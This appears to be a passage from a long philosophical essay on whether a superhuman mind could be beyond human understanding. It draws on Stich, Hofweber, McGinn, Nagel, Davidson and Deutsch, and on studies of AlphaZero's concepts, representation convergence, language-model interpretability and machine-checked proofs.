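In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, although it cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some critics read the answers more charitably and argued that the students had taken "more likely" to mean "more plausible",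 or had taken the first option to mean that Linda was not a feminist.

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich rejected the idea that any creature we can interpret must be rational. People often reason badly, and others easily understand them because those others would have made the same mistakes. Stich concluded that a creature must resemble us for us to interpret it, but need not be rational. If a being is too different from us, we can't describe its states as beliefs with contents we recognise, but that doesn't show that its thinking works badly.

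Stich then asked why anyone should want true beliefs. Hilary Putnam had imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. According to the usual theory, the English word "water" does not refer to this liquid, so a traveller who points at it and thinks "that is water" has a false belief. But one could easily define another relation between words and things, under which "water" refers to both liquids. Stich calls beliefs that are correct under this other relation TRUE*, and the traveller's belief is one of them. If the liquid quenches thirst equally well, TRUE* beliefs will serve her just as well as true ones. Stich argued that there are endless relations of this kind and that our intuitions pick out one of them for no reason that most people would care about on reflection.

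True beliefs are not always the most useful. In one of Stich's examples, a man correctly believes that his flight leaves at a certain time, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had thought it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived. Stich concluded that we should judge ways of reasoning by how well they bring about what their users value. The best way of reasoning may differ between people, and between humans and other creatures.

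These arguments are weaker against claim 2 than they seem. The traveller's TRUE* belief is useful because it lets her correctly predict that the liquid will quench her thirst, so it passes the test of accurate prediction whatever "water" refers to. The flight is a single unlucky case, like the thirteenth banknote in Legg and Hutter's game. A man who regularly got departure times wrong by an hour would miss many safe flights. Stich does give a reason not to define intelligence by true belief. By his standard, a mind with a strange logic and beliefs nobody could call true would still reason well if it got what it wanted, so he would have no grounds for calling it unintelligent.

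Hilary Kornblith objected in 1993 that Stich's standard depends on truth, because finding out which of two ways of reasoning brings about more of what someone values requires true beliefs about their results. But the reasoner doesn't have to hold those beliefs. Engineers could run two couriers for a year and keep the one that delivered more parcels. Natural selection can favor one way of reasoning over another without anyone holding beliefs about their results. However, a mind that had to choose between its own ways of reasoning would need a reliable record of how each had worked.

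## Whether such a mind would be beyond human understanding

Claim 4 is that a mind without a model of the world would be ineffable, meaning that people could never express or grasp its thinking, even with unlimited time and help. This is stronger than saying that the mind would have a strange logic, which might only make it hard to follow. The claim is plausible only if some things are beyond human understanding in this sense, and philosophers disagree about whether any are.

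### Four obstacles to understanding

Someone who can't understand how another mind thinks may face any of four obstacles:

- The thinking is too long. Each step is simple, but no one could get through all of them in a lifetime.
- It uses concepts that people lack but could learn. Isaac Newton had no concept of an electromagnetic field, but a good teacher could surely have given him one.
- It uses concepts that people could never have, just as a honeybee could never have the concept of an economic crisis.
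- It contains no reasons. If Block's conversation machine came about by accident, nobody could discover why it prefers one sensible reply to another, because there is nothing to discover.

A mind would be ineffable only if understanding it required concepts that people could never have. *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber 2018) gives an example of something that is merely too long to state, the distance between every pair of sand grains on Earth. With about 10^24 grains there are 5 × 10^47 distances, and a person who stated one per second would need more than 10^40 years. But she could easily state any one of them, and lacks only the time and memory to state them all. The accidental machine isn't ineffable either, because anyone who knows that it looks up stored sentences, and that they got there by chance, has the whole explanation.

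Hofweber proposes a test for the strict sense. A fact is ineffable if a creature that grasped it and had mastered our language could never explain it to us, however hard it tried. An ineffable fact is different from an unknowable one. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even, but both possibilities are easy to state.

### Accuracy and intelligibility

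Claim 4 assumes that a mind without a good model would be hard to understand. But how accurate a model is and how easily people can follow it are separate matters:

| | People can follow it | People cannot easily follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate over its usual range | Newton's laws | A detailed weather simulation |
| Wrong about something important | Ptolemy's system | An incoherent trained network |

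How accurate a model is does not determine whether people can understand it. A weather simulation may divide the atmosphere into hundreds of millions of boxes and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Meteorologists understand the equations, but no one could follow the whole calculation that led to a particular storm. A student can learn Ptolemy's system from a textbook, even though it is false. The network that learned the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan had most of its map missing, and at first nobody could tell how it found its way.

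Both examples in the right-hand column are hard to follow, but neither is impossible to explain. The weather simulation is hard to follow only because of its length, and researchers later explained part of the taxi network's success when they found that it contained a kind of compass.

A simple description can also be nearly as useful as a complete one. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a car's differential, the gears that let its wheels turn at different speeds. A simulation of every atom would predict things that a description of the gears would not, such as when a worn tooth will slip. But the description makes precise predictions as long as the gears mesh, and the point at which it stops applying is clear.

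A mind could therefore be beyond human understanding only if it had concepts that people could never have, regardless of how accurate its model is. Whether such concepts exist depends on the limits of human minds.

### Chomsky and Fodor on bounded minds

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the American linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He has often compared people to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction.

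Chomsky argues that whatever makes a mind good at one thing also limits it. In his view, children learn their first language quickly because they consider only certain kinds of grammar, so they could not learn a language with a very different grammar in the same way. He thinks scientists likewise choose their theories from a limited range that human minds can form.

However, people have more than one way to learn. Adults learn formal logic and programming languages by study, though these have grammars unlike those of any natural language. A limit on one ability does not limit the whole mind if another ability can make up for it.

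The American philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its own structure restricts what it can think, and argued that almost any theory of the mind implies such bounds. For example, if people could think only by combining simple ideas from their senses, they could never have a thought that couldn't be built from those ideas.

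Fodor's earlier argument about learning would make the bounds very strict. He held that a person can learn a concept only by guessing what it applies to and testing the guess. But she can make the right guess only if she can already express in thought what the concept applies to. Learning would then never provide a new basic concept, and a being born with different basic concepts could have thoughts that no human could ever have. Critics replied that, on this view, people in the Stone Age must have been born with everything they needed to think about carburettors. Fodor accepted this for many years, but most philosophers took it as a sign that his account of learning was wrong.

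### McGinn on consciousness

Chomsky and Fodor give general reasons to expect limits, but the British philosopher Colin McGinn claimed to have found a specific one. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Suppose all of a creature's ideas were copies of what it had perceived, as David Hume believed human ideas were. It could see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom.

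McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they wonder how the brain produces consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. When people look inward, they find their conscious states, but not how these depend on the brain.
3. When they look at the brain, they find only things arranged in space, and nothing of that kind could explain consciousness.
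4. When scientists infer something they can't see, they do so to explain what they have observed. Observations of the brain are purely physical, and neither consciousness nor the property behind it is needed to explain them.
5. People form concepts of the brain and of consciousness only in these ways.
6. Therefore people can never form a concept of the property that explains consciousness.

McGinn says more intelligence of the same kind would not help people explain consciousness, however large our descendants' frontal lobes become. He thinks a different kind of mind might find the problem easy if it could think about brains and consciousness as people think about numbers, without relying on its senses or on introspection. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, Fodor's review in the London Review of Books, summarises this view by suggesting that people may be "smart in the wrong way" for the problem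 rather than too stupid for it.

The weakest steps are 3 and 4, which depend on what people can imagine now. McGinn describes an earlier judgement of this kind that seems to have been wrong. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that the true science of matter would always be beyond us because our ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition, not really an argument, and fits poorly with the history of ideas.

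Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accept that people might never find the right answer satisfying, but argue that this would not prevent people from stating it. For example, physicists write down the equations of quantum mechanics and use them with great success, although nobody can picture what they describe the way one can picture gears.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1998) is also more hopeful. He describes his position as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism", because he thinks our present concepts are at fault and could develop. If he is right, people could learn the missing concept.

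McGinn also argues that no one can form a concept of an experience they could never have, so people can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. A superior mind with unfamiliar senses might have many experiences that people can't conceive of. But Hofweber's definition of ineffability excludes failures to convey how something feels. Biologists can explain how a bat uses echoes to catch a moth without knowing what the hunt is like for the bat.

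### Nagel's people with a mental age of nine

Nagel gave a different argument for limits in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He pointed out that people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old cannot learn the general theory of relativity or Gödel's theorem, a famous result about the limits of mathematical proof. He then imagined a species in which everyone was like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

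1. The members of this species could talk and learn a great deal, but some truths would be beyond them.
2. Those truths would be just as true if no cleverer beings existed. Gödel's theorem doesn't depend on anyone understanding it.
3. Higher beings could stand to us as we stand to this species. They could then correctly say that there are things we cannot conceive.
4. This would still be true if the higher beings did not exist.
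5. There may therefore be truths that no human could ever conceive.

A review of the book in The New York Review of Books made the same point with the example of a dog that can't understand calculus. Nagel's example is better in one respect, because his imagined people could wonder whether there was anything they couldn't understand.

The analogy depends on why they can't understand relativity. If they can't keep enough steps in mind at once, the obstacle is length, and notes or a computer might help. The analogy supports the existence of ineffable truths only if they would lack the necessary concepts whatever help they had. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel still calls it "perfectly possible" that our "intrinsic cognitive limitations" put the truth about the place of mind in nature beyond our reach (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012).

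### Facts that no human language can state

Hofweber sets out further arguments that some facts are ineffable, although he rejects their conclusion. One is that human minds evolved to deal with fairly stable, medium-sized objects, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything. Another is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if what is true and what people can say matched exactly.

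Another argument for ineffable facts is that there are more facts than sentences. A human language has a finite vocabulary and every sentence has a finite length, so there are only as many possible sentences as whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that there are more real numbers (all those with a decimal expansion, even an endless one) than whole numbers, and for each real number there is a separate fact, namely that it is a real number. But a helpful alien could name any of these numbers for us, and we could then state the fact about it, so this kind of fact isn't ineffable by Hofweber's test.

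The more serious possibility is that human thought lacks some way of putting ideas together. "The bridge is shut" links an object to a property. "The bridge is shut because the river is high" uses "because" to link two statements. A mind with nothing like "because" could learn a name for every object and still be unable to state why the bridge is shut. People may likewise be unable to state some facts because they lack other ways of linking ideas.

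If so, people may still never run into the limit by, for instance, opening a door and finding that they cannot describe what is behind it. Hofweber explains why by comparing human thought to arithmetic with whole numbers, including zero and the negatives. Adding, subtracting or multiplying any two of them always gives another whole number. A being that knew only these numbers and operations would never come across ½, although there are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1. If it could also divide, it would find them immediately. Hofweber's "sub-algebra hypothesis" is that human thought is closed in a similar way, so that whenever people can describe something, they can also describe what caused it and what explains it.

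This is awkward for anyone who believes in an ineffable superior mind. Suppose such a mind designed and built a bridge for a reason no human could think of. People could describe the bridge, and might even trace every electric current in the machine that designed it, but they couldn't describe the reason for the design, so the hypothesis would be false in this case. Meeting such a mind could therefore reveal a limit on human understanding that had been hidden.

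Hofweber thinks that, if the hypothesis is true, people should be modest about grand questions, such as whether everything is made of matter, but need not worry about ordinary ones, such as why the sky is blue. He applies the same distinction to intellectual humility in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018).

Hofweber himself concludes that there are no ineffable facts, and his argument depends on how words like "something" work. If I need an assistant, it follows that I need something, though there may be no particular person I need. "Something" here sums up sentences such as "I need an assistant" and "I need a holiday" rather than picking out an object. Hofweber thinks "every fact" works in a similar way. To say that people can state every fact is then to say that they can state that snow is white, that the river is high, and so on for every sentence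 of human language. Each of these claims is true, so people can state every fact. On this view, even aliens with better technology could not represent more facts than we can.

Hofweber admits that his view of language is open to dispute and that the question is largely empirical. He also allows that aliens might have states humans can't share, and insists only that these would not represent facts. If such states helped the aliens build their spaceships, humans would still lack something important, even if he is right.

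### Davidson against alien concepts

Davidson doubted whether the idea of concepts wholly unlike ours makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he assumes that minds that share a system of concepts speak languages that can be translated into each other. A mind with completely different concepts would then speak a language that no one could translate into ours.

People can recognise an unfamiliar being's noises as speech only if they credit the being with detailed beliefs and intentions. They can hardly do that without translating some of what it says, so anything that convinced them it was speaking would also help them translate its speech.

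Davidson agrees that we can't settle the matter just by defining a language as something we can translate. He imagines that we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian directly. The Saturnians might report that Plutonians have thoughts unlike any of ours. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

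Davidson also rejects the idea that different schemes can "fit the evidence" equally well. He argues that saying a theory fits all possible evidence adds nothing to saying it is true. A scheme wholly unlike ours would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable. But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true through statements such as "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white," where the second half translates the first. He thinks that without any translation, we no longer know what "true" means when we apply it to the foreign language.

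Nagel replies that a member of his imagined species might suspect that there are truths none of them could understand, and would be right. Another member might answer, as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of truths they could never put into their language. We know this answer would be wrong, so we have reason to distrust the same argument when we make it about ourselves.

A defender of Davidson can point out that we could translate everything these people say. They lack some of our concepts but share many of them, and Davidson's main argument concerns a complete failure of translation. He discusses partial failures separately and argues, using the principle of charity, that we can't clearly distinguish a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

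Partial failure of translation is more realistic. A superior mind might speak perfect English and report that some of its thoughts can't be put into English. A sceptic could doubt that these were really thoughts, but that would be hard if the mind used them to make correct predictions that no human could make. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that people could recognise a mind that shared none of their concepts, but a weak reason to deny that a mind could have all our concepts and others besides.

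### Deutsch and universal computation

The British physicist David Deutsch disagrees with McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people can understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case comes from computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that, given the right instructions and enough time and memory, can carry out any calculation that any other computing machine can. A person with enough pencils and paper can do the same. If a superior mind's thinking is a computation, a person could in principle carry out every step of it.

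In practice, a person would take far too long to work through a neural network's arithmetic. A network with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word. A person doing one per second without rest would need about 6,300 years to produce that word.

Unlimited time would not be enough to understand such a mind either, because people can carry out steps without understanding them. A child can do long division correctly without knowing why the method works. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, but never learns the language. Someone who worked through a superior mind's calculations by hand could likewise reach its conclusions without understanding its reasons.

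Turing's result is not enough to support Deutsch's claim, so he adds a theory of how people understand things, in which they guess at explanations, criticise the guesses and replace the bad ones. He thinks this process can reach any explanation, so he calls people "universal explainers". Other minds might be faster or have better memories, but he thinks people can close such gaps with computers. He also says that supposing part of the world is beyond human understanding is like appealing to the supernatural.

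McGinn's view is a clear counterexample to this last charge. He insists that the link between brain and consciousness is no more miraculous than the one between the liver and bile, and that the mystery comes entirely from how people form concepts. The world could be fully explicable even if humans couldn't explain all of it.

Deutsch and Hofweber also disagree about the comparison with animals. Hofweber's argument from analogy places minds on a scale, with honeybees below us and possibly other beings above. Deutsch thinks there is a threshold instead. A machine that can only add is less capable than a universal computer, but no computer can perform a calculation that a universal one couldn't perform in principle. If explanation has a similar threshold and people are past it, a superior mind would differ from ours only in speed, memory and knowledge.

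Mathematicians have a precise definition of computation and a proof that universal machines exist, but nobody has a comparable definition or proof for explanation. The main evidence that human explanation is universal is that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, have also explained stars and atoms. But we would expect the same success if people had explored only the part of reality that their concepts can reach, just as a being restricted to whole numbers would find an answer to every sum it could write.

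### Understanding intelligence and following a mind

Following a superior mind's thoughts is different from understanding what intelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons to think intelligence itself is understandable.

First, earlier claims of ineffability have usually turned out to be wrong. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry, but scientists later explained much of what had seemed to require one. This is a good reason not to treat present ignorance as permanent, but it can't rule out the kind of ineffable facts Hofweber describes, since people would never have noticed them.

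Second, intelligence has regular patterns. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas brains that evolved when people were chipping stone axes later designed nuclear reactors. This would be very surprising if each task required its own unrelated principles. This makes some common principle likely, but it could be complicated, and there could be other ways to be intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares's third reason is that much about human thinking is still undiscovered. A mother can often predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal model of the brain. She does this without simulating any neurons, so she must be using some pattern that scientists have yet to describe. They also mention people with amnesia who tell the same joke again and again in the same words, which suggests a stable process in the brain that researchers could eventually trace.

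Fourth, researchers have already made progress. They have precise accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and how strongly evidence supports it. They also fully understand some machines that outperform people in one area, such as Deep Blue. But the accounts describe ideal reasoners such as AIXI, and Deep Blue can only play chess, so neither yet explains how a real system can be good at many things.

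Yudkowsky and Soares use a log fire to illustrate the difference between understanding intelligence and following a mind. Scientists know what fire is and how to start and control one, but nobody can predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away. The difference can be measured with Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million chess positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position per second, a programmer who understood every line of its code would still need more than 1,100 years to check its work on a single move.

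Large language models are even harder to understand, because engineers train them instead of writing out their rules. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may be no short, complete description of how ChatGPT works, since the mechanism behind one kind of behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network. Scientists could then understand learning and prediction in general and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a fact about one messy system, and deny that intelligence has to be messy to work.

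## Whether people can learn the concepts of superhuman systems

Deep Blue could calculate far more than any person, but its knowledge of chess came from people. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games. It also plays better than any human, so researchers can use it to test whether people can learn a superior player's concepts.

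*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the activity inside AlphaZero's network. It is harder to find out whether AlphaZero also has concepts that human players lack, and whether players could learn them.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the internal space of AlphaZero's network, represented by a list of numbers, v. Multiplying v by the network's activity, z, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

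AlphaZero chooses a move by trying out possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for directions that satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. For things AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They favoured directions with few non-zero numbers, to leave out irrelevant information.

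This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

- Complexity: they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
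- Novelty: they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction better from the network's activity during AlphaZero's games than from its activity during human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both the teachability and novelty tests.

### Teaching four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts. For each concept, they first tried to solve four puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried four new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

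| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the percentages in both versions of the paper fit 7 of 16. If 7 of 16 is right, the group improved from 25 per cent correct to 46 per cent. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

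One of the concepts involved improving one's own pieces while exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which would provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and planned to retreat it to the natural square afterwards. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid, but which works here only because the pawn has moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster's score on the four puzzles for this concept rose from zero to two.

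Another player did not seem to learn a concept about giving up material to gain space. They found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected the right move in a later one.

Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, and that these rules limit which ideas they consider. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and readily switches between the two sides of the board. On this account, many of its new concepts are unfamiliar combinations of ideas players already have, which would explain why grandmasters could learn some of them from a few examples.

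The evidence is modest because only four people took part, each studied different concepts, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves, although the researchers point out that players at this level already do so routinely. The researchers also find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common, so a player may have learned to use a concept without being able to state it.

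The selection of concepts matters even more for claim 4. Grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had been able to learn, so a concept that nobody could learn from examples would probably never have reached them. The study therefore shows that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but not whether they can learn all of them. It also doesn't show that people couldn't learn the discarded concepts, since many may have been useless or already familiar.

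Chess is also an unusually favourable case. People invented its rules, and a grandmaster can follow AlphaZero's plans move by move on an ordinary board. A system far better than people at science might reason about things that people have no comparable way to represent.

### Whether different networks converge

People could learn the concepts of superhuman systems more easily if all capable minds came to represent the world in much the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that AI models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if human brains share this representation, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains.

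One way to measure the similarity of two networks is to compare neighbours. Suppose both networks process the same 1,000 pictures. For each picture, a researcher lists its ten nearest neighbours in the first network, meaning the ten other pictures that produce the most similar responses. The researcher then makes the same list for the second network and counts the pictures that appear on both. If there are four, the overlap is 40 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The researcher can include a language model by giving it captions of the pictures.

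Other methods compare all the pictures at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table for each network that shows how similar its responses to every pair of pictures are. After adjusting the tables so that every row and column averages zero, one calculates

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where K and L are the tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other.

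Large networks can get high scores by accident. Suppose two networks respond to 1,000 pictures with unrelated random numbers. If each response has 100 numbers, the CKA score is about 0.09, but if it has 1,000, the score is about 0.5. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each offer 576 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so bigger networks have more chances of a lucky match.

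Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for these effects by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's response to a bridge might be matched with the other's response to a dog. This shows how high the scores get when there is no real correspondence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which inputs are neighbours after the correction, but the trend in CKA and other overall measures largely disappeared. The models were like two maps of a town that agree on which houses are next door but not on the distances between them.

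Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) then showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the overall trend because of how it treats the best match across layers. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It suggests, more modestly, that models learn similar statistical patterns from whatever produces their data, and warns that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

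Most large models learn from text and photographs produced by people, so they may resemble each other partly because they share these human sources. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments might not follow the trend. Even complete convergence among superior systems would not guarantee that people could understand them. If human concepts fit the world poorly, such systems might agree with each other and differ from us.

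### Reasons to expect alien concepts

Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, gives three reasons why a machine with general intelligence might develop concepts unlike ours. There may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, and the ones people use may reflect human needs and brains. Unfamiliar concepts may also be more useful, for instance for making difficult scientific predictions. Finally, the world may be very different from how people describe it, so models would look less human as they became more accurate.

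Developing new concepts takes computing power, and so does using some of them. Calculating a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics is much harder than calculating it from Newton's laws. But new concepts can make problems easier, as when a mathematician recognises that a puzzle is a case of a problem she already knows how to solve.

Del Rivo expects only some kinds of concept to become alien. A system may find no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change, since physicists have replaced many of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, while the concept of a dog has stayed much the same. Del Rivo also expects new specialised concepts, useful only for a particular activity. Nobody would think of a pawn without the idea of a game like chess, and a machine may invent activities that people have never considered.

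This is a good argument that superhuman systems could have concepts unfamiliar to people, but a weaker one that they could have concepts people could never learn. Del Rivo compares the difficulty to a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500. Those people would have found the concepts very hard, but their descendants learned them. The AlphaZero study is a small example of the same pattern, since experts learned some of the system's specialised concepts that were new to them. Neither case shows whether people could learn the concepts of a mind that was further ahead of them.

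### What a language model can put into words

Language models learn from human writing, so many of their concepts should have names. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding such concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing that word, immediately or later on. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get one direction per word. They call activity that combines a small number of these directions the "J-space". Typically about 25 directions are active at once.

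The method can reveal unspoken steps in reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70 per cent of 50 such prompts.

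The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity at any layer, but its share of the variance does not measure its share of the processing. In a recording with a loud hum, the hum can account for most of the variance even though it carries none of the words. Gurnee and colleagues do not estimate the J-space's share of the processing, but Anthropic says in a summary of the research that most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

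They also suppressed the most active directions. In the strongest version of this test, the model answered almost none of the questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and its scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed. The J-space therefore matters most when the model has to combine information flexibly.

Activity outside the J-space can represent things people easily understand, such as the length of a line. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it kept track of the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When someone asked for the length of a line, the number appeared there.

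The method is poorly suited to finding alien concepts because it starts from existing words. Concepts that need more than one word may show up only in fragments, and a list of active words doesn't show how the model connects those words. Some results made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or meaningful content that nobody recognised. The study shows that people can read part of a present model's reasoning, but this method might detect far less in a more capable system trained on something other than human language.

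### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, people can know that a conclusion is true without understanding the mind that reached it. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by Astra, an unreleased model, to ten problems. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and staff helped write up the results and translate them into Lean.

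Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but the ten proofs contain none. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had said that it is hard to establish whether a research-level proof is correct without expert review. Checking proofs in Lean addresses this difficulty, but somebody still has to check that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

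A correct proof may do little to explain its result. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. We can prove this by noting that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so if the rule holds for one number, it also holds for the next. But many people only see why it is true when they arrange dots in a square and find that each odd number adds an L-shaped border that makes the next larger square.

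Some mathematical results have no known simple explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They needed a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof-checking program could verify in full. This let mathematicians be more confident that the theorem was true, but it did not give them a simpler reason why.

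A person can still look up every term in a proof of this kind and follow any single step, because Lean accepts only terms that someone has defined from basic notions. The manuscript for OpenAI's ten results is 249 pages long, or about 25 pages per problem, which is not unusual for a mathematical paper. The proofs may leave out how the model came up with its ideas and why it tried one approach before another. If the model used concepts that cannot be expressed in Lean, they would not appear in the finished proof.

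OpenAI's results also include only successes. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (2026) that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The ten proofs therefore show that a current system can solve some hard problems in terms people can check, but not how reliably it does so.

A far superior system might produce a proof with a trillion steps, which a computer could confirm but nobody could understand as a whole. Outside mathematics, people would often have weaker evidence that a result was correct. For example, no program can check a new medical treatment by logic alone, so people would have to test it on patients, and they could learn that it worked without finding out how the system had thought of it.
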